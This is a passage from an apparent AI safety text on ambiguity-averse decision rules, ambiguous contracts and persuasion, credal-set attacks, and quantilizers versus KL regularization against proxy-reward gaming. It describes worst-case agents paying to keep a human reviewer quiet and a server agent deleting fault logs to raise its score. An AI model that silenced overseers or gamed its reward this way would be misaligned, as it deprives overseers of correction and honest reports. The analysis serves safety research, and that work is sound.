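Their proof assumes the agent might make any permissible later choice, so the guarantee can fail if a tie-breaker rules some of those choices out. Suppose the agent uses maximality but refuses bets by default. It knows it will refuse this bet whichever answer it hears, so hearing the answer is worth 0 under every distribution, while not hearing it is worth 10. Maximality then requires the agent to avoid the evidence. Refusing by default can therefore make an agent averse to information, even though it looks like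 the safest way to break a tie. Breaking ties with a precise prior from the credal set doesn't have this effect, because Good's theorem applies to an agent that knows it will follow that prior.

### Listening to an adviser of unknown reliability

Dilation can arise in a common situation in human oversight. Suppose that half of all updates are sound, that installing one costs 40 units, and that a sound one is worth 100. A human reviewer offers to say whether the next update is sound. The agent has no idea how often the reviewer is right, but assumes that the rate is the same for sound and faulty updates. This has the same structure as the coin problem, with "the update is sound" replacing heads and "the reviewer is right" replacing X. After the reviewer answers, the agent's credence that the update is sound could be anything from 0 to 1.

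A worst-case agent that foresees this would pay up to 10 units to keep the reviewer quiet. It has no hidden goal and no hostility to people. Knowing that the reviewer is right at least half the time isn't enough to change its mind, since it would still pay up to 5. If r is the lowest reliability it finds plausible and r is at least 0.4, it expects to install only when the reviewer approves, so hearing the review has a lower expectation of

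0.5 × (100r − 40) = 50r − 20

This exceeds 10 only when r is above 0.6. An agent meant to welcome human information therefore needs a good minimum estimate of how reliable that information is. It is least likely to have one when the overseer is new or the question is unusual.

An agent that commits itself to a whole plan has no reason to silence the reviewer, because it can plan to install the update whatever the reviewer says and keep the expected profit of 10. But if the reviewer's reliability could be anything from 0 to 100%, the worst-case rule selects this plan, and the agent lets the reviewer speak but ignores the advice. Following a reviewer who is always wrong would lose 20 on average. A record of past reviews could raise the lowest plausible reliability, and the agent would start to follow the advice once that figure passed 60%.

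## Can others exploit an ambiguity-averse agent?

Another party may profit from an agent's ignorance and withhold probabilities on purpose, unlike in the reviewer example, where nobody meant to hide the reviewer's reliability from the agent. Different actions may have their worst cases under different probabilities. By choosing which probabilities to be vague about, a counterparty can therefore make some actions look bad to an agent that judges actions by their worst cases, without making the action it wants the agent to take look any worse.

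### A contract with a hidden payment rule

Suppose a client hires an AI agent to check components, half of which are faulty. An inspection costs the agent 1 unit and produces a report of "sound" or "faulty". The agent can also skip the inspection and always report "sound", or always report "faulty". The client sees only the reports, so its payments can't depend on anything else.

No single payment rule makes inspecting worthwhile. If the client pays s for a report of "sound" and f for a report of "faulty", inspecting earns (s + f)/2 − 1 on average. Always giving the better-paid report without inspecting earns at least (s + f)/2.

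Now suppose the client seals one of two rules in an envelope without saying how likely each one is. One rule pays 2 for "sound" and nothing for "faulty", and the other does the reverse.

| Action | Value if only "sound" pays | Value if only "faulty" pays | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
| Always report "sound" | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Always report "faulty" | 0 | 2 | 0 |

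A worst-case agent is indifferent between the three actions. If the client raises the payment to 2.20, inspecting is worth 0.10 under both rules, while each fixed report still has a lower expectation of 0, so the agent inspects. The client then pays 1.10 on average under either rule, so it has no reason to prefer one, and the agent can believe that either might be in the envelope. A Bayesian agent wouldn't inspect, because whatever probabilities it gives the two rules, one of the fixed reports is worth at least 1.10.

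*Ambiguous Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2023) analyses contracts of this kind in general. With a single payment rule, an employer can't get an agent to take an action if some mixture of other actions produces the same outcomes equally often at a lower cost. With several possible rules, the employer fails only if a single other action produces those outcomes equally often at a lower cost. In the inspection contract, a mixture of the two fixed reports produces the same outcomes as an inspection, but neither report does so alone.

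In one of their examples, vagueness raises the employer's profit. Hard work costs the agent 0.75 and always leads to one of two equally likely kinds of success, each worth 2 to the employer. The agent can instead aim for only one kind, which costs 0.25 and succeeds half the time. The best ordinary contract pays 1 for either kind, leaving 1 for the employer and 0.25 for the agent. If the employer instead offers 1.50 for one kind without revealing which, it gets the same work for 0.75 on average. Its profit rises to 1.25, and the agent's gain falls to zero.

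The employer can gain much more than this. If no outcome is worth less than zero to the employer, the best ambiguous contract can earn up to n − 1 times as much as the best ordinary one, where n is the number of actions open to the agent. If some outcomes harm the employer, there is no limit on how many times as much it can earn. When the agent has only two actions, the employer gains nothing from ambiguity. The employer never needs more than n − 1 payment rules, each of which pays for a single outcome. Dütting, Feldman and Rashti (2025) find in *Succinct Ambiguous Contracts* that an employer with one rule fewer than it needs may lose half its profit, so it may exploit the agent much less with a short contract than with a long one.

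The agent can always decline, so a contract can't reduce its lower expectation below what it would get by doing nothing. Occasionally both sides benefit from vagueness. In another example from *Ambiguous Contracts*, it raises the employer's profit from 3 to 4 and the agent's gain from 0 to 0.2 by making a more productive action possible.

An agent could also insist on contracts that an employer can't exploit by being vague. Dütting and colleagues prove that a class of payment rules has this property exactly when, for any two rules in it, one pays at least as much as the other for every outcome. Rules that pay a fixed share of the revenue meet this condition. An agent that knows only that its share is between 10% and 20% can plan on 10%, and the employer gains nothing by leaving the exact share unstated.

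### Tossing a coin

An agent facing the inspection contract can do better by tossing a coin between the two fixed reports. At a payment of 2.20, the toss is worth 0.5 × 2.20 = 1.10 under either rule, while inspecting is worth 0.10. The same defence works in the example with two kinds of success, where tossing a coin between the two easier efforts is worth 0.125 to the agent and hard work is worth 0. The employer then has to pay at least 1 on average to get hard work again, as in the ordinary contract.

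Dütting and colleagues prove that this holds for all such contracts. If the agent can randomize, every ambiguous contract has an ordinary counterpart that gives both sides the same payoffs. Howard Raiffa made a similar argument against Ellsberg in 1961. A person who tosses a coin to decide whether to bet on black or yellow wins with probability 1/3, whatever mix the urn holds, so the bet is no longer ambiguous.

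The defence depends on when the agent reasons. Suppose the coin has landed and the agent is due to report "sound". That report again has a lower expectation of 0, while inspecting is still worth 0.10, so an agent that reconsiders at this point will inspect. Economists disagree about whether such coin tosses remove ambiguity for people. An AI agent's designers can settle this for their own system by making it keep to the plan it chose before the toss.

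The client must also be unable to change the rule after it sees the report, or it would never pay. And the defence harms everyone else, since the client now pays 1.10 for random reports on components that nobody has checked. The coin toss might please a developer who wants an agent that resists exploitation, but one who wants honest inspections would prefer that the agent not use it.

### Sellers and organizers who keep an agent guessing

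A seller can use the same method on a buyer. Di Tillio, Kos and Messner (2012), in *The Design of Ambiguous Mechanisms*, study a seller who doesn't know how much a buyer values an object. The seller commits to a rule that sets the price and the buyer's chance of getting the object based on the value the buyer states, but shows the buyer only a list of rules that includes it.

Suppose the object is worth 1, 2 or 3 to the buyer, with equal probability. The best fixed price is 2, which earns the seller 1.33 on average. The seller can earn more by hiding which of the following rules it has chosen.

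| Value the buyer states | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No sale | Sale at 1 |
| 2 | Sale at 2 | Buyer pays 1 for a 50% chance of the object |
| 3 | Sale at 2.50 | Sale at 2.50 |

If the buyer is honest, each rule earns the seller 1.50 on average. A buyer who values the object at 3 gains 0.50 by being honest. If this buyer claimed a value of 2, they would gain 1 under the first rule but only 0.50 under the second. If they claimed a value of 1, they would gain nothing under the first rule. No lie has a better worst case than honesty, and the same is true for buyers with lower values. At a fixed price of 2, the buyer who values the object at 3 would have gained 1.

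Di Tillio and colleagues find that the seller needs at most N − 1 rules when the buyer has N possible values. The seller's share of the gains increases as the possible values become more numerous and each becomes less likely, and in the limit the seller takes all the gains. The seller gains nothing by hiding the rule from a buyer who maximizes expected utility. The benefit of hiding it also depends on the buyer not randomizing. In the example, a buyer with a value of 3 can claim 1 with probability 20% and 2 with probability 80%, for an expected gain of 0.80 under either rule.

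*Mechanism Design With Ambiguous Communication Devices* (Bose and Renou, 2011) shows that vague messages can have a similar effect. In its example, an organizer asks two agents for private information. If the second agent is of the more common type, which has a probability of 2/3, the first agent gets 2 for honesty and 3 for lying. Otherwise, the first agent gets 1 for honesty and 0 for lying. On average, the first agent therefore gets 2 for lying and about 1.67 for honesty.

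Before asking its question, the organizer sends the first agent a coded message that identifies the second agent's type. The code is one of two opposites, and the agent doesn't know which. Whatever the message, the second agent is certainly of the common type under one code and certainly not under the other. This is dilation again, but here the organizer causes it deliberately. The agent has learned nothing it can use, but its worst case is now 1 for honesty and 0 for lying, so it tells the truth.

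This scheme depends on how the agent updates, unlike the seller's scheme, which involves no new evidence. It works on an agent that applies Bayes' rule to each distribution separately and then compares worst cases again. An agent that planned to lie and kept to its plan would ignore the message. Bose and Renou acknowledge that their method extends what an organizer can achieve only if agents are in some way dynamically inconsistent, meaning that they may abandon a plan they judged best in advance, which the infra-Bayesian update is designed to prevent.

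In both examples, the exploited party ends up telling the truth, which suggests human overseers could use these methods too. Bose and Renou mention a tax authority that decides whom to audit by drawing from an urn of unknown composition. Developers could schedule checks on an ambiguity-averse AI agent in the same way. But an agent that keeps to its plans and randomizes would be harder for both criminals and developers to influence.

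### Manufactured doubt

A company can also use vagueness to turn people against a competitor. In the main example of *Ambiguous Persuasion* (Beauchêne, Li and Li, 2018), a drug company wants a physician to prescribe its brand-name drug instead of a cheaper generic. Suppose the brand costs 2 units more and always works. The generic has a 50% chance of not working, in which case the patient loses 3 units. Its expected loss is 1.5 units, less than the brand's extra cost, so without further information the physician prescribes the generic.

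The company commissions a study and commits to its design in advance. If the physician has precise credences, the company's best study always reports an ineffective generic as ineffective, and reports an effective one as ineffective half the time. Three quarters of the results are therefore unfavourable to the generic. After such a result, the generic has a 2/3 chance of being ineffective and an expected loss of 2, which is just enough for the physician to choose the brand.

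If the physician judges each drug by its worst case, the company can get the brand prescribed every time. It commissions a perfectly accurate study with two possible results, A and B, and leaves unclear which one means "ineffective". Whichever result the physician sees, they can't rule out that the generic is ineffective. The generic's worst-case loss is therefore 3, so the physician prescribes the brand.

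Cheng (2020), in *Ambiguous Persuasion under Dynamic Consistency*, objects that this physician abandons a better plan. Before the study, always prescribing the generic has an expected loss of 1.5 and always prescribing the brand has a loss of 2, whatever the letters mean. A physician who keeps to the generic ignores the letters. One who expects to abandon that plan would accept up to 0.5 in extra loss to avoid hearing about the study. Cheng proves that if the receiver is dynamically consistent and both sides follow the worst-case rule, the sender can do no better with ambiguous messages than with ordinary ones.

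Cheng also finds that consistency doesn't protect the receiver completely, because a sender who is less averse to ambiguity than the receiver can sometimes gain. *Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication* (Cheng, Klibanoff and colleagues, 2024) allows for milder degrees of ambiguity aversion and works out when the sender gains. The sender never gains if the receiver has only two actions, so the consistent physician is safe. With three or more actions, the sender may gain by being vague about which of two sources a message comes from, as long as both sides prefer the same source. In some of these games the receiver benefits too, because the sender can use the better source more often.

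These results also assume that the sender can't secretly choose the meaning of its messages. If the drug company could, the physician might work out the meaning from the company's interests. Cheng suggests leaving the choice to a third party or to a draw from an Ellsberg urn. A stranger who contacts an AI agent online may have no believable way to commit to either.

The evidence for all these forms of exploitation comes from economic theorems about idealized players, not from measurements of software agents or language models. A real agent may not calculate its lower expectations precisely enough for a finely balanced contract to exploit it.

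A less precise attack is to convince the agent that a false claim might be true. Suppose an attacker wants the agent in the update example to leave its company's servers unpatched. The agent has good evidence that the fault rate is 5%, well below its break-even point of 25%. The attacker publishes a plausible but false report that the rate is 40%. If the agent adds this figure to its credal set because the report might be true, the lower expectation of installing falls from 8 to −6 and the agent waits. A Bayesian would still install unless it gave the report a probability of more than about 57%.

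An attacker can use doubt to steer an agent as well as to stop it. If the attacker casts doubt on every safe option except one, the worst-case agent will choose the remaining one, as the physician does. An attacker could also stage false alarms to make Cohen and Hutter's agent use up its mentor's time. If the attacker has also deceived the mentor, deferring to the mentor may be what the attacker wants. Attackers with a copy of the agent can test beforehand which doubts are most effective.

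Designers could require a claim to pass a test before it widens the credal set, such as a check on who benefits from the claim or how accurate its source has been. But a strict test would also make the agent slower to act on true warnings from unfamiliar sources, and ambiguity aversion is supposed to make it take such warnings seriously.

### Control of the default

An agent that uses maximality with a fixed default is vulnerable in a different way. If its credal set is wide, whoever chooses the default makes most of its decisions. In the update example, maximality permits both installing and waiting, so an attacker can spread a faulty update by switching the company's setting to automatic installation, without changing the agent's beliefs.

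Bewley's inertia protects the agent from bad offers that need its consent, because no series of trades it accepts can leave it worse off by its own standards. The agent loses this protection when silence counts as consent.

Suppose the agent manages a contract with a storage supplier. The supplier may propose new terms at any time, and they take effect unless the agent objects. Once replaced, terms are never available again. The agent has two priors about future demand and objects only if the current terms are better under both.

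| Terms | Value under the first prior | Value under the second prior | Why the agent doesn't object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 10 | |
| First change | 12 | 6 | Better under the first prior |
| Second change | 7 | 7 | Better under the second prior |
| Third change | 9 | 3 | Better under the first prior |
| Fourth change | 4 | 4 | Better under the second prior |

After four changes, the contract is worth 4 under both priors instead of 10. Each pair of changes lowers its value by 3, and the supplier can continue indefinitely. A Bayesian that gives the two priors equal weight objects to the first change, because it lowers the contract's value from 10 to 9. A Bayesian that is confident enough in the first prior accepts the first change but objects to the second. A worst-case agent also objects to the first change, because it would reduce the contract's lower expectation from 10 to 6.

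The agent could defend itself by remembering the terms it has given up and objecting to any change that is worse, under every prior, than some earlier set of terms. It would then accept the first change but block the second, since 7 is less than the original 10. It would need to keep a record and recognize the changes as one sequence, but a patient supplier might spread them over different contracts or copies of the agent. Designers could also prevent other parties from setting the default by having the agent treat only its operator's instructions as the status quo and examine everything else as a proposal.

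An attacker could similarly manipulate an agent that compares outcomes with a baseline, such as Taylor's baseline of immediate shutdown. Making shutdown more harmful makes more actions acceptable to the agent. For example, the attacker could make a vital service depend on the AI, so that a somewhat harmful plan looks better than switching the AI off.

### Exploiting an agent with a precise prior

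An agent with precise credences can also be exploited by someone who knows more than it does. Suppose an agent with a credence of 50% in some event will pay up to $50 for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. A trader who knows that the true chance is 30% can sell it the ticket for $50 and gain $20 on average. An agent that follows the worst-case rule with a credence ranging from 20% to 80% would pay at most $20, so the trader can't profit on average by selling it the ticket.

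The advantage reverses if the agent already faces a loss. Suppose both agents will lose $100 if the event happens, and the trader offers insurance. The precise agent will pay up to $50, which gives the trader an average profit of $20. The worst-case agent will pay up to $80, which raises the average profit to $50. Ambiguity aversion makes an agent hard to tempt with a gamble but willing to overpay for protection. The worst-case agent would therefore be a better target for criminals who can both create the danger and sell protection from it. The mugger's threat is the extreme version of this scheme.

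A careful Bayesian can reduce its losses by treating the trader's eagerness as evidence. If only well-informed traders offer tickets at $50, the offer gives the Bayesian a reason to lower its credence. But this requires a good model of who makes such offers and why. An agent without one may do better with a wide range of credences when it buys tickets, and with a precise credence when it buys insurance.

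## Are quantilizers and KL-regularized training forms of worst-case reasoning?

An agent's reward can mislead it even when nobody is trying to exploit the agent. Designers can rarely write down everything they want, so they give the agent a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for what they want. An agent that maximizes this score may find an action that scores highly without doing what the designers wanted. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of an agent tasked with winning money on the stock market, which has no reason to care whether it causes a crash.

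A common precaution is to keep the agent close to a base policy of trusted or human-like behaviour. A quantilizer limits how much more likely the agent is than the base policy to take any given action. KL regularization subtracts from the reward a penalty that grows as the agent departs from the base policy. Neither method is defined in terms of ambiguity, but each selects the same policy as the worst-case rule would for an agent that doesn't know how far its proxy reward overstates the true value of its actions.

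### How a quantilizer chooses

Jessica Taylor introduced quantilizers in 2015. A quantilizer ranks actions by their proxy reward and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of the base policy's actions. It imitates the base policy when q is 1, and as q approaches 0, it comes to pick only the best-scoring action that the base policy ever takes.

Suppose an agent runs a company's servers, and its proxy reward is higher when the logs record fewer faults. The base policy is what human engineers do.

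| Action | Proxy reward | Probability under the base policy | Probability with q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the fault logs | 100 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Rewrite the scheduler | 60 | 4.9% | 49% |
| Tune the settings | 40 | 25% | 50% |
| Routine maintenance | 20 | 70% | 0% |

The first two actions have a combined probability of 5% under the base policy, so the quantilizer fills the rest of its top 10% with settings changes. It then divides each included share by 0.1 so that the shares sum to 1. A maximizer would always delete the logs.

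Let p(a) be the base policy's probability of action a, and π(a) the agent's. A quantilizer never takes any action more than 1/q times as often as the base policy, so π(a) ≤ p(a)/q. Suppose each action also has a hidden cost c(a) that is never negative and averages k under the base policy. The agent's average cost is then

Σ π(a) c(a) ≤ Σ p(a) c(a) / q = k/q

With q = 0.1, the agent's actions do at most ten times as much harm on average as the base policy's. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the harms are or which actions cause them. If deleting the logs does 500 units of hidden harm, the average harm is 0.5 for the engineers, 5 for the quantilizer and 500 for the maximizer.

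### Why quantilizing is the best reply to a hidden cost

Taylor also proved that no other policy does better against an adversary who chooses the costs. The adversary sees the agent's policy and may give any action any non-negative cost, provided the average under the base policy is at most k. It does the most damage by finding the action with the highest ratio π(a)/p(a) and giving that action a cost of k/p(a). This uses up the whole allowance, because p(a) × k/p(a) = k. The agent then loses k times the ratio, so the lower expectation of a policy is

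E_π[r] − k × max over a of π(a)/p(a)

where r is the proxy reward.

Suppose the agent never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as the base policy does. To earn the most proxy reward, it should give the best-scoring action as much probability as this limit allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does. The policy with the highest lower expectation is therefore a quantilizer for some value of q. If an agent takes an action that the base policy never takes, the adversary can make that action arbitrarily harmful, so the agent has no guarantee.

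This is the worst-case rule applied to a set of possible reward functions. Each function is the proxy reward minus a penalty that the adversary may choose. If doing nothing is worth 0 and every other option has a negative worst-case value, the agent should do nothing.

The same calculation shows how to choose q. Suppose the proxy rewards of the base policy's actions are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and k is 0.5. The top fraction q of actions then has an average proxy reward of 100 − 50q.

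| q | Average proxy reward | Highest average cost | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 5 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 50 | 49.5 |
| 0.001 | 99.95 | 500 | −400.05 |

The best value of q here is 0.1. In general, the agent should keep including lower-scoring actions until the next one scores no more than the guaranteed value. With q = 0.1, the lowest-scoring action it includes scores 90, which is also the guaranteed value. If k rises to 8, the best q is 0.4 and the guaranteed value falls to 60.

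The designers therefore need an estimate of k. Vanessa Kosoy suggests using the average amount by which the proxy reward exceeds the true value under the base policy, counting any underestimate as zero. Designers could estimate this average by carefully evaluating a sample of ordinary actions. But if one action in a million does 500,000 units of harm, it adds 0.5 to k, and a sample of 1,000 actions has only a 0.1% chance of including it.

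When q is moderate, an agent can easily approximate a quantilizer by drawing N actions from the base policy and taking the one with the highest score. No action becomes more than N times as likely as under the base policy, so the cost bound is the same as for q = 1/N. In the example with evenly spread rewards, the best of ten draws scores about 91 on average, compared with 95 for an exact quantilizer. For very small q, the agent would need too many draws and would have to search for good actions instead, but no known algorithm does this efficiently in general. LessWrong's *Quantilization* therefore describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

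### Hidden benefits and Carey's experiments

The optimality result depends on hidden costs never being negative. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) considers proxy rewards that may also underestimate the true value. If the overestimates are bounded but the underestimates are not, the best guarantee comes from either maximizing the proxy reward or imitating the base policy. If neither is bounded, only imitation has any guarantee.

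Suppose the base policy takes two actions equally often, one with a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other with a hidden cost of 1,000. The base policy looks harmless because the hidden effects average zero. But if the harmful action has a slightly higher proxy reward, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 always takes it. The cost bound still holds, because the base policy's average cost is 500 when benefits don't count. Designers who measured only the net effect, however, would have set k to zero. Taylor worried that many human actions are like this, with large remote effects that cancel out on average, in which case a quantilizer could keep most of the harm and lose the benefits.

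Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed proxy rewards. In a pinball game, for example, players can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer is assumed not to want. The base policy was a set of recordings of people playing. Agents that maximized the proxy reward exploited the flaws and did badly by the true measure, and the quantilizers did better than these agents on all three tasks. Compared with imitation, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better at making a one-legged robot hop, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks.

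The theory guarantees a benefit only in the pinball task, where the hidden effect is always harmful, yet the quantilizers did best at hopping. This may be due more to the amount of data than to the theory. There were 3,835 recordings of hopping but only 380 of pinball, so the best 1% of the pinball recordings is about four games. The neural networks also only approximated the distribution that a true quantilizer would use.

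### The adversary behind a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to take actions that earn reward. In the KL-regularized version, the agent maximizes

E_π[r] − (1/β) × KL(π‖p), where KL(π‖p) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/p(a))

The KL divergence measures how far the agent's policy departs from the base policy, and is zero if they are the same. A lower β makes departures more expensive. Developers commonly use a penalty of this kind when they train language models on human preferences, with the model from an earlier stage of training as the base policy. The policy that maximizes the expression is

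π(a) = p(a) × e^(βr(a)) / Z, where Z = Σ p(a) e^(βr(a))

The link to worst-case reasoning comes from convex duality. The KL divergence is a convex function of the policy, which means it is shaped like a bowl. At every point, such a function equals the highest of its tangent planes. Each plane here corresponds to a list of penalties D(a), one for each action, so the KL term can take the form

(1/β) × KL(π‖p) = max over D of { E_π[D] − (1/β) × (E_p[e^(βD)] − 1) }

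To find the maximum, set the derivative with respect to each D(a) to zero. This gives π(a) = p(a) e^(βD(a)), so

D(a) = (1/β) × ln(π(a)/p(a))

With these penalties, E_p[e^(βD)] is the sum of the agent's probabilities, which is 1. The second term in the braces is then zero, and the first is the KL term.

Now allow only penalties for which E_p[e^(βD)] ≤ 1. For these, the expression in braces is at least E_π[D], so E_π[D] can't exceed the KL term. The penalties that reach the maximum meet this condition, so the adversary can still use them. Therefore

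E_π[r] − (1/β) × KL(π‖p) = min over D of E_π[r − D], subject to E_p[e^(βD)] ≤ 1

A KL-regularized agent maximizes the left side, and the right side is the lower expectation of its policy when an adversary may subtract any allowed penalty from the reward.

For the best policy, D(a) = r(a) − (1/β) ln Z, so r(a) − D(a) is the same for every action. Suppose β is 1 and the base policy has two actions.

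| Action | Base probability | Reward | Agent's probability | Penalty D | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 90% | 1 | 55% | −0.49 | 1.49 |
| Unusual | 10% | 3 | 45% | 1.51 | 1.49 |

The adversary makes the unusual action worse and the usual one better until the agent is indifferent between them. The agent then can't improve its result by changing its probabilities, and the adversary can't worsen it by changing its penalties. A quantilizer with the best q faces a similar adversary. In the earlier example with q = 0.1, the adversary's cost lowers every score above 90 to 90. This cost averages 0.5 under the base policy, which is the full amount k allows.

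This result developed over several papers. Ortega and Lee described the adversary for a single decision in 2014. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) proved that a related method, which rewards an agent for choosing more randomly, is equivalent to planning against an adversary who changes the reward. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka) used duality to extend the equivalence to a broader class of penalties. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) derived the exact limits on the adversary for KL and a wider family of divergences.

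Brekelmans and colleagues also explained an oddity in the 2019 result. In one of Eysenbach and Levine's examples, a bandit has two arms with rewards of 2 and 1. The adversary changes both rewards to about 2.31, more than either original reward, so the agent seems to be preparing for higher rewards. Measuring the same policy's distance from a base policy that picks both arms equally often subtracts ln 2 from both values, leaving about 1.62. The adversary then lowers the better arm's reward by 0.38 and raises the worse arm's by 0.62.

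In a small grid world, Brekelmans and colleagues gave an agent a reward of 5 for reaching a goal and −1 for stepping in water. On the square beside the goal, the adversary lowered the reward for moving to the goal and raised the reward for moving towards the water. Agents with a lower β were safe against larger changes to the reward, but their guaranteed value was lower.

### How much can each adversary charge?

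A quantilizer's adversary can put its whole allowance on one action, so the largest penalty it can give action a is k/p(a). The KL adversary must keep p(a) × e^(βD(a)) at or below 1, so its penalty D(a) can be at most (1/β) × ln(1/p(a)).

| Base probability of the action | Most that the quantilizer's adversary can charge | Most that the KL adversary can charge |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 10k | 2.3/β |
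| 10⁻³ | 1,000k | 6.9/β |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1,000,000k | 13.8/β |
| 10⁻¹² | 10¹²k | 27.6/β |

When an action's probability falls from one in a million to one in a trillion, the hidden harm that the quantilizer's adversary can assign to it grows a millionfold, while the harm the KL adversary can assign only doubles. KL regularization therefore protects only against much milder hidden harms from rare actions, which are the actions most likely to do something the designers never considered.

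The KL adversary must also raise the reward of some actions in order to penalize others, but penalizing a rare action requires only a small increase. If it raises the reward of every other action by 0.01/β, it can lower the reward of an action with a base probability of one in a million by about 9.2/β.

The difference affects how the server agent behaves. As before, deleting the logs does 500 units of hidden harm in the table below, and the other actions do none.

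| Agent | Chance of deleting the logs | Average proxy reward | Average hidden cost | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.1% | 27.0 | 0.5 | 26.5 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1% | 50.4 | 5 | 45.4 |
| KL, β = 0.03 | 0.8% | 32.4 | 4.1 | 28.3 |
| KL, β = 0.1 | 36% | 66.6 | 182 | −115 |
| Maximizer | 100% | 100 | 500 | −400 |

With β = 0.1, the KL adversary can subtract at most 69 from the reward for deleting the logs, so the agent isn't protected against a loss of 500. Lowering β to 0.03 makes the agent delete the logs about as rarely as the quantilizer does, but it also makes the agent reluctant to make the harmless improvements, because the KL penalty applies to those too. The example favours the quantilizer because the harm is concentrated on one rare, high-scoring action. If the proxy reward's errors were small and fell on common actions, a KL penalty could be enough.

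If its rewards lie between 0 and R, a KL-regularized agent does have a bound like the quantilizer's, since it takes no action more than e^(βR) times as often as the base policy. But this factor grows exponentially with R, and it is about 22,000 for the server agent with β = 0.1. A quantilizer's factor stays at 1/q however high the proxy reward goes.

### Many decisions in a row

The quantilizer's bound applies to a single choice. An agent that quantilizes each of n choices separately can make a particular sequence up to (1/q)^n times as likely as the base policy would. Even with q = 0.5, 20 choices allow a factor of about a million. To keep the factor for 20 choices below 100, q would have to be at least about 0.79, which leaves the agent little room to improve on the base policy.

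Taylor illustrates this with an agent that names two numbers between 0 and 1 and earns their sum. The base policy picks both uniformly at random. An agent that quantilizes each number separately with q = 1/8 always picks two numbers above 0.875. If harm occurs only when both numbers are that high, this agent causes it 64 times as often as the base policy. An agent that quantilizes the pair with the same q chooses uniformly among pairs that sum to at least 1.5, and causes the harm only eight times as often as the base policy.

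If the total cost is the sum of separate costs for each choice, quantilizing every choice is safe, because it multiplies the expected total by at most 1/q. But some harms come only from a pattern of choices. In another of Taylor's examples, an agent buys or sells one share every minute, and the base policy does either with equal probability. Another computer records the trades as 0s and 1s and runs the file as a program after a million trades. An agent could write a dangerous program this way while at most doubling the probability of each trade. Taylor didn't expect separate quantilizers to do this, but the example shows that designers can't assume the total cost is a sum of separate costs.

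The KL penalty for a whole sequence is the sum of the penalties for its steps, because the logarithm of a product of ratios is the sum of their logarithms. An agent with a KL-regularized objective is therefore already comparing whole sequences.

Kosoy developed a version of quantilization for Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states and its action determines the probabilities of the next state. The hidden cost belongs to the states, and the base policy's average cost, weighted by how much time it spends in each state, is at most η. (Earlier moments may count for more than later ones.) The agent then maximizes

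average reward − η × max over s of (share of time in s under the agent / share of time in s under the base policy)

Suppose engineers use administrator rights 0.1% of the time and η is 0.2. If the agent's plan uses them 2% of the time, the ratio of the agent's use to the engineers' is 20, and the agent subtracts 0.2 × 20 = 4 units from the plan's value. Only the highest ratio counts, so the agent can spend up to 20 times as long in any other state as the engineers do without increasing the penalty. The designers need to set only η, and the agent finds the best ratio.

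Kosoy proved that if the weight on later rewards shrinks at a constant rate, the best policy needs to look only at the current state, though unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to choose at random. A computer can find this policy in polynomial time, so this kind of quantilizing isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary planning. That is encouraging for small problems, but to rule out the program in the trading example, the state would have to include the recorded file, and a million trades can produce 2^1,000,000 different files.

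### What the equivalence shows

The adversary is one way to interpret the agent's choices, and the agent need not reason about an adversary at all. Bayesian updating is another, since the formula for the best KL-regularized policy has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the base policy as the prior and e^(βr) as the likelihood.

Eysenbach and Levine also found an interpretation of their method that involves no adversary. Suppose a cookie is in one of two jars, with probabilities of 80% and 20%, and an agent with no memory keeps choosing a jar until it finds the cookie. It needs the fewest attempts on average, 1.8, if it chooses the more likely jar two thirds of the time. Their method selects this policy if the reward for each jar is half the logarithm of its probability. The agent therefore behaves as if it were guarding against an adversary, even though its credences are precise.

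The set of possible rewards also differs from a credal set that an agent forms from evidence. The designers fix the limits on the adversary when they choose the base policy and β, or k for a quantilizer. Evidence that the proxy reward is accurate doesn't narrow the set unless someone changes β or k. A developer who chooses β to make training run smoothly also sets a limit on the hidden costs that the agent hedges against, but has no particular reason to think that limit is right.

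Both methods treat rewards as ambiguous, but not the agent's world-model. Eysenbach and Levine point out that their adversary changes rewards, while ordinary robust control considers changes in how the environment responds to actions. This difference matters less for a single choice, because an action's cost can cover any bad result, including one the agent failed to predict. Even with a very inaccurate world-model, a quantilizer takes no action more than 1/q times as often as the base policy. In Kosoy's version, though, the agent calculates how often it will visit each state from transition probabilities that it takes as known. If those are wrong, it may spend far more time in a dangerous state than it planned.

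Both methods do put the ambiguity where it makes an agent cautious. In the power grid example, the ambiguity was about doing nothing, and the worst-case rule recommended a blackout. With these methods, the guarantee gets worse as the agent departs from the base policy, so a quantilizer remains unlikely to take a drastic step that people almost never take, whatever its proxy reward. MIRI makes a similar point about an agent that might build a maximizer to do its work. An agent that only wants a good enough result could find this an excellent plan, but a quantilizer will rarely choose it if it is very improbable under the base policy.

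The agent's safety therefore comes from the base policy. If people take a disastrous action once in a billion decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 may take it once in a million, and a system that makes a million decisions a day could then cause a disaster daily. An AI company's base policy is also usually a model trained to imitate people, and that model may take dangerous actions more often than people do. Under KL regularization, rare but enormous errors in the proxy reward can also overwhelm the penalty.

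## When does staying close to a base policy fail to keep an agent safe?

A KL penalty keeps an agent close to its base policy, which is usually a model that imitates people. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that an agent can stay close to such a model and still behave in ways those people never would.

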